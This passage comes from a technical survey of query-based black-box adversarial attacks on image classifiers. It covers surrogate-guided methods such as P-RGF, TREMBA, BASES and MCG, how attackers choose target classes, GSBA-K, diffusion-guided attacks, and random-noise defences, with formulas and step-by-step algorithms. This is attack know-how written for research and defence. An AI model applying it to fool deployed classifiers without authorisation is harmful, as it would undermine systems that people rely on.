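*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews several explanations for this agreement. One group found that different models share many of the directions in which a perturbation changes the label, and that these directions line up with the gradient of the loss. Another found that different models have similar boundaries between classes. Later theory gives lower bounds on transfer that depend on how similar the models' training data and gradients are.

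This kind of agreement helps much less in targeted attacks. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports that one well-known transfer attack succeeds up to 87.9% of the time when untargeted, but at most about 20% of the time when targeted.

### A better starting point

The simplest hybrid attack is a warm start. The attacker computes an adversarial example on the surrogate and sends it to the target. If it fails, the attacker begins a score-guided search from that image instead of the original.

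Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, used four ImageNet surrogates to give NES a warm start, with an L-infinity limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255. In untargeted attacks, the warm start reduced the mean number of queries from 924 to 441 on VGG19, but only from 872 to 733 on MobileNetV2. The reduction was probably larger on VGG19 because one of the surrogates was VGG16, a close relative.

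### A better direction: P-RGF

A warm start uses the surrogate once. P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), which Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, uses it at every step. It estimates the target's gradient $g$ from random directions, much as NES does, but tilts every direction toward the surrogate's gradient. Let $v$ be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length one. Each direction is

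$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is a random vector of length one perpendicular to $v$, and the weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the directions ignore the surrogate, and at $\lambda = 1$ they all equal $v$.

The best weight depends on the cosine between the two gradients, $\alpha = v \cdot g / \|g\|$. The attacker doesn't know $g$ but can estimate both parts of this fraction. One query a short distance along $v$ gives the slope $v \cdot g$. For the length of $g$, the attacker measures the slopes along $S$ random directions $r_s$ of length one. Each has a squared cosine of $1/d$ with the gradient on average, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, so

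$$\|g\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(r_s \cdot g)^2}.$$

Cheng and colleagues used ten directions, which gives a typical error of about 22%. They repeated the measurement only every ten steps because the length changes slowly.

With $q$ directions per estimate, they proved that the weight giving the smallest expected error is

$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{d+2q-2} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{d+2q-2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2 dq-\alpha^4 d(d+2q-2)-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

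One step of the attack is then:

1. Compute $v$ on the surrogate at the current image.
2. Estimate $\alpha$. If it is negative, reverse $v$.
3. Calculate $\lambda^*$. If it is 1, use $v$ as the gradient estimate and go to step 5.
4. Draw $q$ directions $u_i$, measure the slope of the target's loss along each with one query, and average the directions weighted by their slopes.
5. Move the image along the estimate and project it back into the permitted region.

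If the surrogate is perfect, $\alpha$ and the weight are both 1. The attack skips step 4 and becomes a white-box attack that uses a couple of queries per iteration to check the cosine. If the surrogate is useless, $\alpha$ and the weight are both 0. The attack then draws random directions perpendicular to $v$, which excludes only one of hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so the estimate is almost the same as it would be without a surrogate. The attack wastes only the checking queries, which average about two per iteration, compared with 50 for the estimate. A surrogate whose gradient points opposite to the true gradient is as useful as one whose gradient points the same way, because step 2 reverses it.

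A surrogate can be far from perfect and still receive the full weight. For Inception v3, with 268,203 input values and 50 directions, the weight reaches 1 once the cosine exceeds 0.019. At a cosine of 0.01, the best weight is 0.013. Fifty random directions would give an estimate with a cosine of only about 0.014, so a surrogate gradient above the cut-off is better than the estimate from those queries. Measuring $v$ and 50 perpendicular directions separately, then adding the results, would raise a cosine of 0.019 to about 0.024. At the cut-off, P-RGF therefore gives up a little accuracy to save 50 queries.

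Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted L2 attacks on ImageNet with a ResNet-152 surrogate and up to 10,000 queries per image. For Inception v3, they allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 16, compared with the limit of 5 used to test Square Attack. Each table cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per successful attack.

| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
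|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| P-RGF, weight fixed at 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| P-RGF, calculated weight | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Random directions on a coarse grid | 99.1%, 910 | 100.0%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| P-RGF on a coarse grid | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

The calculated weight cut queries by 43% on Inception v3 and by 61% on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. The fixed weight saved far fewer queries. The surrogate's gradient matches the target's most closely at the start of an attack, so no single weight suits the whole search. The saving was smaller on the coarse grid, which already supplies some of the same information.

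P-RGF can also do worse than plain NES. When Huang and Zhang attacked classifiers of handwritten digits, P-RGF succeeded on 68.5% of images for a target with the same architecture as the surrogate, while plain NES succeeded on 97.9%. The formula minimises the error of a single gradient estimate, which does not guarantee that the sequence of steps will reach an adversarial example. Huang and Zhang attribute the result to the surrogate's gradient, which holds only local information and can mislead the search.

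### Subspace Attack

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) adds surrogate gradients to the bandit method. In each round, it improves its running guess with the gradient of a surrogate picked at random from a small set, instead of a random direction. The search cannot find any part of the target's gradient that the surrogates' gradients miss, so the attacker also uses dropout, switching off random units or layers in the surrogate before computing each gradient, to get many different gradients from each model. The share of units switched off rises from 5% to 50% during the attack.

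Subspace Attack used three ResNet surrogates against Inception v3, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. It failed on 1.1% of images and averaged 462 queries when it succeeded, while the bandit method with both priors failed on 4.2% and averaged 887. On PNAS-Net, an architecture found by automated search, Subspace Attack failed on 4.2% of images and averaged 680 queries, compared with 12.1% and 1,437 for the bandit method. The gain was smaller for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where the mean for one network fell from 5,003 queries to 4,360.

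### A smaller space to search

P-RGF and Subspace Attack still build the perturbation pixel by pixel. TREMBA, the main method in Huang and Zhang's paper, searches over the inputs to a generator, a network that produces perturbations. An encoder $E$ turns the image into a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder $D$ turns $z$ into a perturbation:

$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(D(z))$$

The output of tanh lies between −1 and 1, so no pixel value can change by more than $\epsilon$. Huang and Zhang first train the encoder and decoder on the surrogates to produce perturbations that push the surrogates' margin below zero. To attack the target, they start from $z = E(x_0)$ and run NES on $z$, querying the target with each decoded image. The search covers 1,568 numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values.

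The table shows targeted attacks on ImageNet that try to make the classifier label an image as a tench, a kind of fish. Each attack could change a pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels and make at most 50,000 queries. If an attack succeeded less often than the best one in the comparison, its mean query count includes a penalty of 50,000 queries for each success it fell short by.

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
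|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 94.9%, 12,283 | 93.9%, 14,418 | 95.7%, 12,538 | 97.8%, 10,276 |
| NES, warm start | 96.3%, 6,854 | 96.0%, 8,737 | 96.6%, 8,627 | 98.0%, 9,375 |
| P-RGF, warm start | 98.1%, 2,262 | 93.6%, 6,309 | 94.7%, 7,263 | 91.6%, 10,048 |
| AutoZOOM | 25.8%, 40,195 | 26.3%, 39,681 | 32.0%, 37,628 | 27.0%, 39,689 |
| TREMBA | 98.5%, 853 | 96.4%, 1,206 | 98.5%, 1,124 | 99.2%, 1,210 |

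AutoZOOM also searches a generator's inputs, but its generator learned only to reproduce ordinary images. Its poor results show that even a small search space has to contain perturbations likely to fool a classifier. TREMBA's perturbations for this class contain patterns resembling fish scales. TREMBA's drawback is that it needs a separate generator for each target class.

Cai and colleagues shrank the space to 20 numbers. Their attack, BASES, assigns a weight to each of 20 surrogates and searches only over the weights:

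1. Give every surrogate the same weight, $w_i = 1/20$.
2. Use exact gradients to find a perturbation that minimises the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses, and query the target with it. Stop if the attack succeeds.
3. Pick one surrogate. Make one copy of the weights with $w_i$ slightly higher and another with it slightly lower, and rescale each copy to sum to one.
4. Compute a new perturbation for each copy and query the target with both.
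5. Keep the weights and image that gave the lower loss on the target. Return to step 3 until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

In targeted attacks limited to changes of 16 brightness levels, BASES succeeded on 95.9% of images on VGG19 with a mean of 3.0 queries, and on 99.7% on ResNeXt-50 with a mean of 1.8. In the same comparison, TREMBA succeeded on 89.2% and 85.1%, with means of 92 and 100 queries. BASES shifts the work to the attacker's computer, where preparing each query took about 18 seconds on one graphics card. It also needs many varied surrogates, which are easy to find for classifying photographs but may not be for other tasks.

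### Learning from earlier attacks

All of these methods treat each image as a fresh problem. Yin and colleagues' Meta Conditional Generator (MCG) carries experience from one image to the next. Its generator takes an image and random numbers and returns a perturbation, so one image can yield many candidates. The training is a form of meta-learning, which prepares a model to adapt quickly to a new task. Here each task is an attack on one image:

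1. Copy the generator's parameters $\varphi$ for each of 16 images.
2. Train each copy for four steps to fool the surrogate on its own image, giving parameters $\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_{16}$.
3. Move the shared parameters toward the average of the copies, $\varphi \leftarrow \varphi + \beta\,\frac{1}{16}\sum_i (\phi_i - \varphi)$, where $\beta$ is a step size, and repeat with new images.

When attacking the target, the attacker first retrains the surrogate's last three layers to reproduce the scores that the target returned in earlier attacks. The attacker then uses the updated surrogate to adapt the generator to the new image, and starts another attack from the generator's perturbation.

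On ImageNet, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, MCG cut the mean number of queries for untargeted Square Attack on Inception v3 from 211 to 124, and the median from 64 to 24. For targeted attacks, the mean fell from 1,789 to 1,455. Success rates were already close to 100%. The test was narrow because its images came from only ten classes and the generator had trained on those classes.

### When surrogate and target differ

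In the main tests of BASES and MCG, the surrogate and target models were trained on the same images and used the same labels. Few attackers of a private model can count on that. Yan and colleagues tested the assumption by training Subspace Attack's surrogates on different sets of images. The target was a CIFAR-10 network, and each cell gives the mean number of queries and the failure rate.

| Surrogates' training images | Without dropout | With dropout |
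|---|---|---|
| The target's own 50,000 | 59, 1.4% | 111, 0.2% |
| 10,000 others | 239, 3.2% | 212, 0.3% |
| 2,000 others | 519, 9.6% | 392, 0.3% |

The attack needed several times as many queries without the target's own data. Part of the increase must come from having fewer images, since the sets differ in size as well as in overlap with the target's data. Still, 2,000 other images were enough for the attack to beat the bandit method, which averaged 713 queries and failed on 1.2% of images. Dropout helped most with the weakest surrogates, cutting the failure rate from 9.6% to 0.3%.

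Yin and colleagues also tested surrogates that shared no labels with the target. When both surrogate and target were trained on CIFAR-10, MCG cut Square Attack's mean query count by a factor of more than five on all four targets. When they trained the surrogate on CIFAR-10 and attacked models trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 different classes, the factor fell to between 1.6 and 2.3. The median was one query in both cases, so the first perturbation still fooled the target on at least half of the images.

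Differences in architecture between surrogate and target can matter as much as differences in data. When Yin and colleagues retrained TREMBA with a single ResNet-50 surrogate, its targeted attacks succeeded on 81.4% of images against ResNet-18 but only 13.3% against Inception v3. BASES avoided this problem in its main test because its 20 surrogates included models closely related to every target: two VGG networks for VGG19, two DenseNets for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50.

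In *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) try to prepare for such differences. Their attack perturbs the surrogate's parameters and internal representations while it computes the adversarial example, so that the result doesn't depend on the details of one model. With one surrogate and no queries, the attack improved the transfer success rate by 19.1 percentage points over the best earlier method.

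### Are the queries needed?

If well-chosen surrogates already produce examples that transfer, the target's scores may add little. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tests this for attacks that use an ensemble of surrogates and reportedly achieve high success with a few queries. The benchmark has 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In some, the surrogates resemble the target. In others, they come from different families, or the target has been hardened against attack. The benchmark also includes baselines that don't use the target's scores to adjust the attack.

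Brau and colleagues found that success depended mostly on the choice of surrogates. Attacks built on ensembles similar to the target transferred well, while those built on ensembles from other model families did much worse. Using the target's scores to adjust the attack never beat a plain average of the surrogates. An attacker did better by sending the target several candidates and checking only whether one had worked.

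An experiment by Cai and colleagues also suggests that much of the improvement over repeated queries comes from having many attempts rather than from using the target's scores. On VGG19, BASES succeeded on 54% of images at the first query and 96% after 50. They also sent the sequence of images that BASES produced against VGG19, in the same order, to six other classifiers without using those classifiers' scores. Nearly every attack succeeded on five of them. On the sixth, a large vision transformer, success rose from 18% to 63%.

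This conclusion doesn't extend to every hybrid attack. Brau and colleagues list eight attacks, including Subspace Attack and BASES but not P-RGF, TREMBA or MCG. When Yin and colleagues used a version of MCG's generator for transfer alone, it succeeded on between 51% and 80% of images across four ImageNet networks. Square Attack starting from MCG's perturbations reached 100% on all four within 10,000 queries. Square Attack alone reached at least 99.4%, so the high success rate here came from using the scores, and the surrogate mainly reduced the number of queries. Scores matter most when the surrogates are poor and the query budget is large.

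The evidence on both sides depends on how researchers set up their comparisons. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer attacks lack a standard evaluation, which can bias the results. Suya and colleagues also gave surrogates to a query attack that had lost to a newer one, and overturned the newer paper's claim that its attack was better.

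### Robust targets

Adversarial training moves a model's class boundaries away from those of an ordinary model, so an ordinary surrogate is less useful for guiding the search. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, MCG left Square Attack's success rates unchanged at 92.4% and 91.4%. It lowered the mean number of queries from 941 to 865 on the first and from 871 to 725 on the second, whereas on undefended networks it often cut the mean by half or more.

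A surrogate helps more when its defences are similar to the target's. Huang and Zhang trained TREMBA on one hardened ImageNet network and attacked another, with perturbations limited to 8 brightness levels and a budget of 50,000 queries per image. TREMBA succeeded on 49.6% of images, compared with 29.7% for NES, but it still failed on about half despite the similar surrogate and large query budget. Brau and colleagues describe attacks on robust models as an open problem, and Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, point out that most earlier tests of black-box attacks used weak defences.

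## Choosing the class to aim at, 2019 to 2026

An untargeted attack can end at any wrong label, but the search still has to move toward some class. A single confidence value shows only the support for the original class, while a full score vector also ranks the classes the input might move into. Each new query updates this ranking. If the interface returns only the top $k$ scores, the attacker can rank only those classes.

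Each query returns a confidence score for every class. An attacker who has tested 50 small random changes to the input to estimate the gradient for one rival class can therefore use the same 50 results to estimate it for any other. Switching rivals at that point requires no extra queries.

### The nearest class may not be the runner-up

The class with the second-highest score looks like the obvious one to aim at, but it may not be the closest. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes the score of class $k$ as $s_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where $w_k$ holds one weight per pixel value. If the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $x_0$, the gap between the original class $y$ and a rival $j$ becomes

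$$s_y(x_0 + \delta) - s_j(x_0 + \delta) = s_y(x_0) - s_j(x_0) + (w_y - w_j)\cdot\delta.$$

The last term can lower the gap by at most $\|w_y - w_j\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$, which happens when $\delta$ points directly against $w_y - w_j$. To close the gap, the perturbation must therefore have a length of at least

$$D_j = \frac{s_y(x_0) - s_j(x_0)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_2}.$$

$D_j$ is the distance to class $j$, and the smallest $D_j$ is the length of the shortest perturbation that reaches a class boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the formula for $D_j$ in a white-box attack. Under an L-infinity limit, the sum of the absolute weight differences replaces the L2 norm in the denominator.

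Suppose a classifier with three classes labels a photograph "cat". Its logit for "cat" is 2 above "lynx" and 3 above "fox", so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the norms of the weight differences are 1 for "lynx" and 2 for "fox", the distances to the decision boundaries are 2/1 = 2.0 and 3/2 = 1.5. "Fox" is nearer, although it has less than half the probability of "lynx", because its logit gap closes twice as fast.

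DeepFool treats a neural network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class under that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the L2 length of the image. DeepFool does not guarantee that they are the shortest possible.

DeepFool needs exact gradients for the denominator, but an attacker who sees only scores can directly compute only the numerator. The attacker could estimate the denominator by measuring how much the gap changes along random directions, which is how P-RGF estimates the length of a gradient. With ten directions, as in P-RGF, and independent errors for the two rivals, the estimates would put "lynx" and "fox" in the wrong order nearly one time in five. Fifty directions would cut this to about one time in fifty, and the attacker could use the same queries for every rival.

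White-box results suggest that it is worth adjusting confidence scores for gradient size when choosing target classes. AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks for testing defences, aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest confidence. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead divides each class's confidence by the norm of that class's gradient before ranking. The resulting attack was five times as fast as AutoAttack and succeeded more often.

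### Following the highest rival, fixing one, or trying several

An attack that minimises the margin, such as Square Attack, targets whichever incorrect class has the highest score at each query, so its target may change between queries. An attacker can also keep targeting the class that initially ranks second, or attack several classes in turn.

The cat photograph shows how these choices can fail. Suppose the attacker can move it only along a line, by up to 1.7 in either direction. Moving right raises the "lynx" score, and moving left raises the "fox" score.

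| Position | Gap to lynx | Gap to fox | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.7 | 3.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0 (original) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.7 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 0.3 |

An attacker who follows the margin in small steps goes right, because every small step left increases the margin. The search ends at 1.7 with a margin of 0.3 and the label still "cat". Targeting the runner-up, "lynx", gets stuck at the same point. An attacker who then targets "fox" succeeds, because the gap to "fox" shrinks with every step left.

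A search with large steps can sometimes escape. From the original position, any step of more than 0.5 to the left lowers the margin and so passes the acceptance test. But once the search has reached 1.7, only a jump of more than 3 would lower the margin. Square Attack's proposals, which move values from one edge of the budget to the other, are more likely to make such a jump than the small steps of a gradient method.

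Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, used a similar example to motivate MultiTargeted, a white-box attack that restarts once for each wrong class and minimises only the gap to that class. They proved that on a linear model, MultiTargeted always finds the best perturbation within a convex budget. Any local minimum of the gap to a single class is also the global minimum there, whereas the margin is the smallest of several gaps and can have a separate local minimum for each wrong class.

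Gowal and colleagues also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. An attack on the margin with two random starts succeeded on 96.2% of the inputs that had an adversarial example. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but only 92.4% of the time when just one was. Attacking the margin is therefore least reliable when few wrong classes are within reach, a situation they regard as typical of good classifiers.

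The gains on real networks were smaller. With equal computation, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for an attack on the margin. For a second such network, the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. Hundreds of extra restarts did not make up the difference. On ImageNet, targeting only the top two wrong classes beat the margin attack on all three networks tested. It also removed the apparent advantage of one defended network over another.

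On a classifier of handwritten digits, the order reversed, and the margin attack was stronger. It lowered accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. This network was far from linear near the test images, so even the gap to a single class could have misleading local minima. In this case, adding random starts with one loss helped more than changing the target class.

A score-guided attacker can't copy MultiTargeted directly, because every target uses up queries. A budget of 10,000 allows about 1,100 queries for each of nine wrong classes, but only ten for each of 999. The attacker has to pick a few classes, and doing so by score alone risks leaving out one like "fox". A sensible compromise would be to follow the margin until it stops falling, then use the remaining queries on one or two other classes, though these experiments do not test this.

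### What a chosen target costs

In a targeted attack, the attacker must reach a chosen class, even if another wrong class would be easier. Guo and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted versions of SimBA on ResNet-50. SimBA accepts any step that moves a single class's probability in the desired direction. For the targeted attacks, they drew the targets at random from the ImageNet classes.

| Attack | Goal | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean L2 distance |
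|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, pixels | any wrong label | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| SimBA, pixels | random target | 100% | 7,899 | 9.53 |
| SimBA-DCT | any wrong label | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |
| SimBA-DCT | random target | 96.5% | 8,824 | 7.04 |

Targeting a random class multiplied the mean number of queries by 4.7 for the pixel version of SimBA and by 6.9 for SimBA-DCT, and more than doubled the distance for both. The targeted attacks could also run for three times as many steps, which may explain why the pixel version succeeded slightly more often in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT had a higher mean number of queries than the pixel version but a lower median (4,854 against 7,038), so a minority of difficult images must account for its higher mean.

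A random target is usually a poor choice for an attacker who can pick any class. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, tested how much ranking classes by score helps on a classifier for PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs covering 20 kinds of object. For each of 100 images, they aimed at the wrong class with the highest score, the wrong class with the lowest score, or a random wrong class. The table gives success rates within an L2 distance of 4 for Square Attack and for their own attack, GSBA-K.

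| Target | Square Attack, 10,000 queries | Square Attack, 40,000 | GSBA-K, 10,000 queries | GSBA-K, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 79% | 94% | 81% | 96% |
| Random | 32% | 58% | 41% | 75% |
| Lowest score | 10% | 28% | 15% | 63% |

The original scores are a good guide to which classes are easy to reach, even though they ignore the denominator in the distance formula. With 10,000 queries, choosing the highest-scoring class instead of a random one roughly doubled the success rate. Extra queries made up for much of the harm from choosing a bad class with GSBA-K, but for little of it with Square Attack.

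This makes targeted results hard to interpret when a paper doesn't explain how the targets were chosen. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) describes an attack that divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and changes each patch as a unit. For an untargeted attack, it hides random sets of patches to find the ones that matter most to the original class, then perturbs those. For a targeted attack, it builds a pool of directions by subtracting the original image from images of the target class, adding directions when progress stalls and discarding unused ones. The attack does not use a ranking of the classes.

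On Inception v3, SPARC's untargeted attacks succeeded on 99.6% of images with a mean of 72 queries, and its targeted attacks succeeded on 65.7% with a mean of 1,614. Four of the five other attacks in the targeted comparison succeeded more often, including BABIES-DCT at 99.2%, but they used more queries and much larger perturbations. SPARC's targeted perturbations had a mean L2 length of 0.48, less than a fifth that of its untargeted ones. This is surprising because targeted attacks are harder, and Ho and colleagues do not state which targets they used. The comparison also mixes attacks with different distance limits. The untargeted figures for Square Attack are identical to those Andriushchenko and colleagues published, so at least some of the baselines probably come from earlier papers.

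### GSBA-K and the top of the list

Some applications show several labels for an image, such as the five most likely, so moving the correct label from first place to second achieves little. GSBA-K attacks the whole list of top $K$ classes. An untargeted attack must push the original class out of the list, while a targeted attack must fill the list with $K$ chosen classes, in any order.

For the untargeted version, let $p_{(K)}(x)$ be the $K$-th highest probability among the classes other than $y$. The attack follows the quantity

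$$F(x) = p_{(K)}(x) - p_y(x),$$

which is positive once $y$ has left the top $K$. When $K = 1$, this is the margin in probabilities with its sign reversed. The attack first looks for any image that meets the goal and then brings it closer to the original:

1. Add each of 30 random low-frequency patterns $z_i$ to the current image and query the results.
2. Compute the direction $g = \sum_i \big(F(x + z_i) - F(x)\big)\,z_i$.
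3. Move the image a distance of 6 along $g$. Return to step 1 until $F$ is positive.
4. Search the straight line between this image and the original, halving the interval each time, to find a point on the boundary.
5. Estimate the gradient again at the boundary point, using $30\sqrt{n+1}$ patterns in round $n$, which starts at zero.
6. Use this gradient to search along a semicircle for another boundary point closer to the original. Return to step 5 until the query budget runs out.

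The diameter of the semicircle in step 6 is the line from the original to the current boundary point, so every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than that point is. If the boundary were flat, the semicircle would pass through the nearest boundary point in its plane, because an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. Label-only attacks typically move along the boundary in this way. Reza and colleagues took the semicircular search from one such attack and used the scores to find a better starting point and better gradients.

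Targeted attacks need a different weighting, because a pattern may raise the probability of one target class and lower that of another. Suppose three target classes have probabilities of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.10. One pattern changes them to 0.13, 0.14 and 0.11, while another changes them to 0.11, 0.12 and 0.11. Both raise the lowest probability by 0.01, but only the first raises all three. In its initial search, GSBA-K counts the target classes whose probability moved in the same direction as the lowest one, and multiplies that count by the sum of their changes. The first pattern gets a weight of 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 and the second gets 1 × 0.01 = 0.01.

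The table compares GSBA-K with a version of Square Attack that Reza and colleagues adapted to the same goals. Both methods attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images or pairs of images. Untargeted attacks had an L2 limit of 2 and 10,000 queries, and targeted attacks had an L2 limit of 4 and 20,000 queries. Each target list came from the classifier's top $K$ labels for another image.

| Classes to change | Untargeted: Square Attack | Untargeted: GSBA-K | Targeted: Square Attack | Targeted: GSBA-K |
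|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 94.6% | 55.5% | 92.2% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 83.7% | 32.2% | 75.6% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 77.3% | 19.3% | 55.5% |
| 4 | 50.5% | 72.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% |

GSBA-K's advantage was largest in targeted attacks. When both attacks were limited to 1,000 queries, Square Attack did slightly better in all four untargeted cases at this distance limit, because GSBA-K had few queries left to refine its boundary point. In targeted attacks, just finding a first boundary point took a median of about 1,800 queries for one target class and 5,700 for five.

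Part of the gap for longer lists may come from how Reza and colleagues adapted Square Attack. The adapted attack's loss compared the lowest-scoring target class with the highest-scoring class outside the target list. When they used the same comparison in GSBA-K, the attack often failed to find a boundary point. Even with a single target, changes in the target's own probability gave better gradient estimates at the boundary than changes in the difference between the target and the highest-scoring other class. An attacker may therefore need the other classes' scores to check whether an attack has succeeded, but get better gradient estimates without them.

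Longer lists remained difficult even with an L2 limit of 20. Targeted success on ResNet-50 fell from 98% for five classes to 69% for ten and 11% for twenty. In a stricter untargeted test, the attack had to replace every class in the original top $K$ with any other classes. It succeeded on 84% of images when $K$ was ten and 30% when $K$ was fifty. Reza and colleagues suggest that the attack becomes ineffective as $K$ approaches half the number of classes, but on ImageNet the targeted version rarely succeeded even at twenty classes, or 2% of the total.

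### Using the runner-up to guide a diffusion model

An attacker can also use the ranking when generating an image. A diffusion model produces images by removing noise in small steps, guided by a text prompt. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first convert the original photograph partly back into noise. As the model restores it over five steps, a score-guided search such as NES or SignHunter alters the model's internal representation of the image. At every query, the target is the wrong class with the highest current score.

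This alone reduced average accuracy across eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% to 21.3%, with a gradient estimator similar to NES and at most 360 queries per image. The attack does not limit pixel changes. Chen and colleagues measured image quality with FID, a statistical distance from a reference set of images, where lower is better. FID rose only from 57.8 for the unaltered photographs to 59.4 for the altered ones.

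They then also used the runner-up class to guide the diffusion model. One extra query per step identifies the current runner-up, which the model receives as an additional prompt. With strong guidance, accuracy fell further, to 11.7%, but FID rose to 67.5 because features of the other class began to appear in the image. On ResNet-50, weaker guidance improved the score-guided search but was much less effective alone. Accuracy was 85.2% with guidance alone, 20.8% with the search alone, and 14.2% with both.

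An alternative that never names a rival class did nearly as well, lowering accuracy to 15.4% with an FID of 60.1. It searches for a small change to the original prompt that brings the classifier closer to an error, which takes up to 61 extra queries per step. Naming the runner-up therefore saves queries, but searching for a prompt preserves the image better. These experiments compared results with and without the guidance, not a fixed target with a changing one, so they don't show whether choosing the target again at every query helps.

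### Does the number of classes matter?

Adding a class to a linear model without changing the others can only shorten the distance to the nearest wrong class, because there is one more wrong class to reach. It can only make a targeted attack harder, because the target's score must also exceed the new class's score. Real classifiers don't meet this condition, since training on more classes changes the weights for all of them.

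The experimental evidence is thin. Guo and colleagues' targeted attacks on ResNet-50 networks took a mean of 322 queries on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 7,899 on ImageNet, which has a thousand. But the ImageNet images also had 49 times as many pixel values, which could account for much of the difference. The results on PASCAL VOC and ImageNet come from different images and networks, and the attacks on two-class and four-class text tasks used texts that differed in subject and length.

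How finely the labels separate similar things may matter more than how many labels there are. If a developer merges "cat" and "lynx" into a single class, changing the prediction from one to the other no longer counts as an error, and the attacker has to reach "fox" or something further away. If the developer instead adds a class for trucks, the nearest other class to a cat photograph probably stays the same. A clean test would train the same network on the same images with coarser and finer labels, then attack both versions with the same budgets. None of these experiments does this, so they don't establish the effect of the number of classes.

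## Defences that alter the returned scores, 2021 to 2026

A score-guided attacker uses the scores mainly to compare inputs. A developer can therefore disrupt the search without changing the model, by altering the scores before returning them so that many of these comparisons give the wrong result. The label stays the same, so most users notice little. This defence makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. Adversarial training tries to remove them, but requires retraining the model.

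Altering the scores causes more classification mistakes if it can change which class ranks first. Otherwise it distorts only the confidence values, which matter to users who, for example, send a medical image to a specialist whenever the classifier's confidence is low. Researchers measure this distortion by the calibration error. They group predictions by stated confidence, compare the confidence in each group with the share of its predictions that are correct, and average the gaps.

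### Noise on the input

The simplest of these defences adds random noise to every input before classifying it. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, worked out how much noise this takes. Each pixel value gets an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\nu$, and every query gets fresh draws. Suppose an attacker compares an image $x$ with a copy moved by $\mu u$, where $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is the attacker's step. If the margin $f$ is roughly linear nearby, with gradient $g$, the attacker measures

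$$f(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - f(x + \nu v_2) \approx \mu\,(g \cdot u) + \nu\, g \cdot (v_1 - v_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the defender's draws. The first term is the signal, with a typical size of $\mu\|g\|$. The second is noise, with a typical size of $\sqrt{2}\,\nu\|g\|$. Protection therefore depends on the ratio $\nu/\mu$. With a step of 0.001 and noise of 0.02, the noise is 28 times as large as the signal, and an attacker who checks only whether the margin fell is wrong 49% of the time. If the step is as large as the noise, the attacker is wrong only 30% of the time.

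Qin and colleagues prove two upper bounds that depend on the ratio $\nu/\mu$. The first is on the number of queries needed for gradient estimation, and it grows with the square of $\nu/\mu + 0.71$. The second is on the probability of a wrong decision in random search. Fu and colleagues object that a defence needs lower bounds. An upper bound limits how much the noise can hinder an attacker, but does not guarantee a minimum effect.

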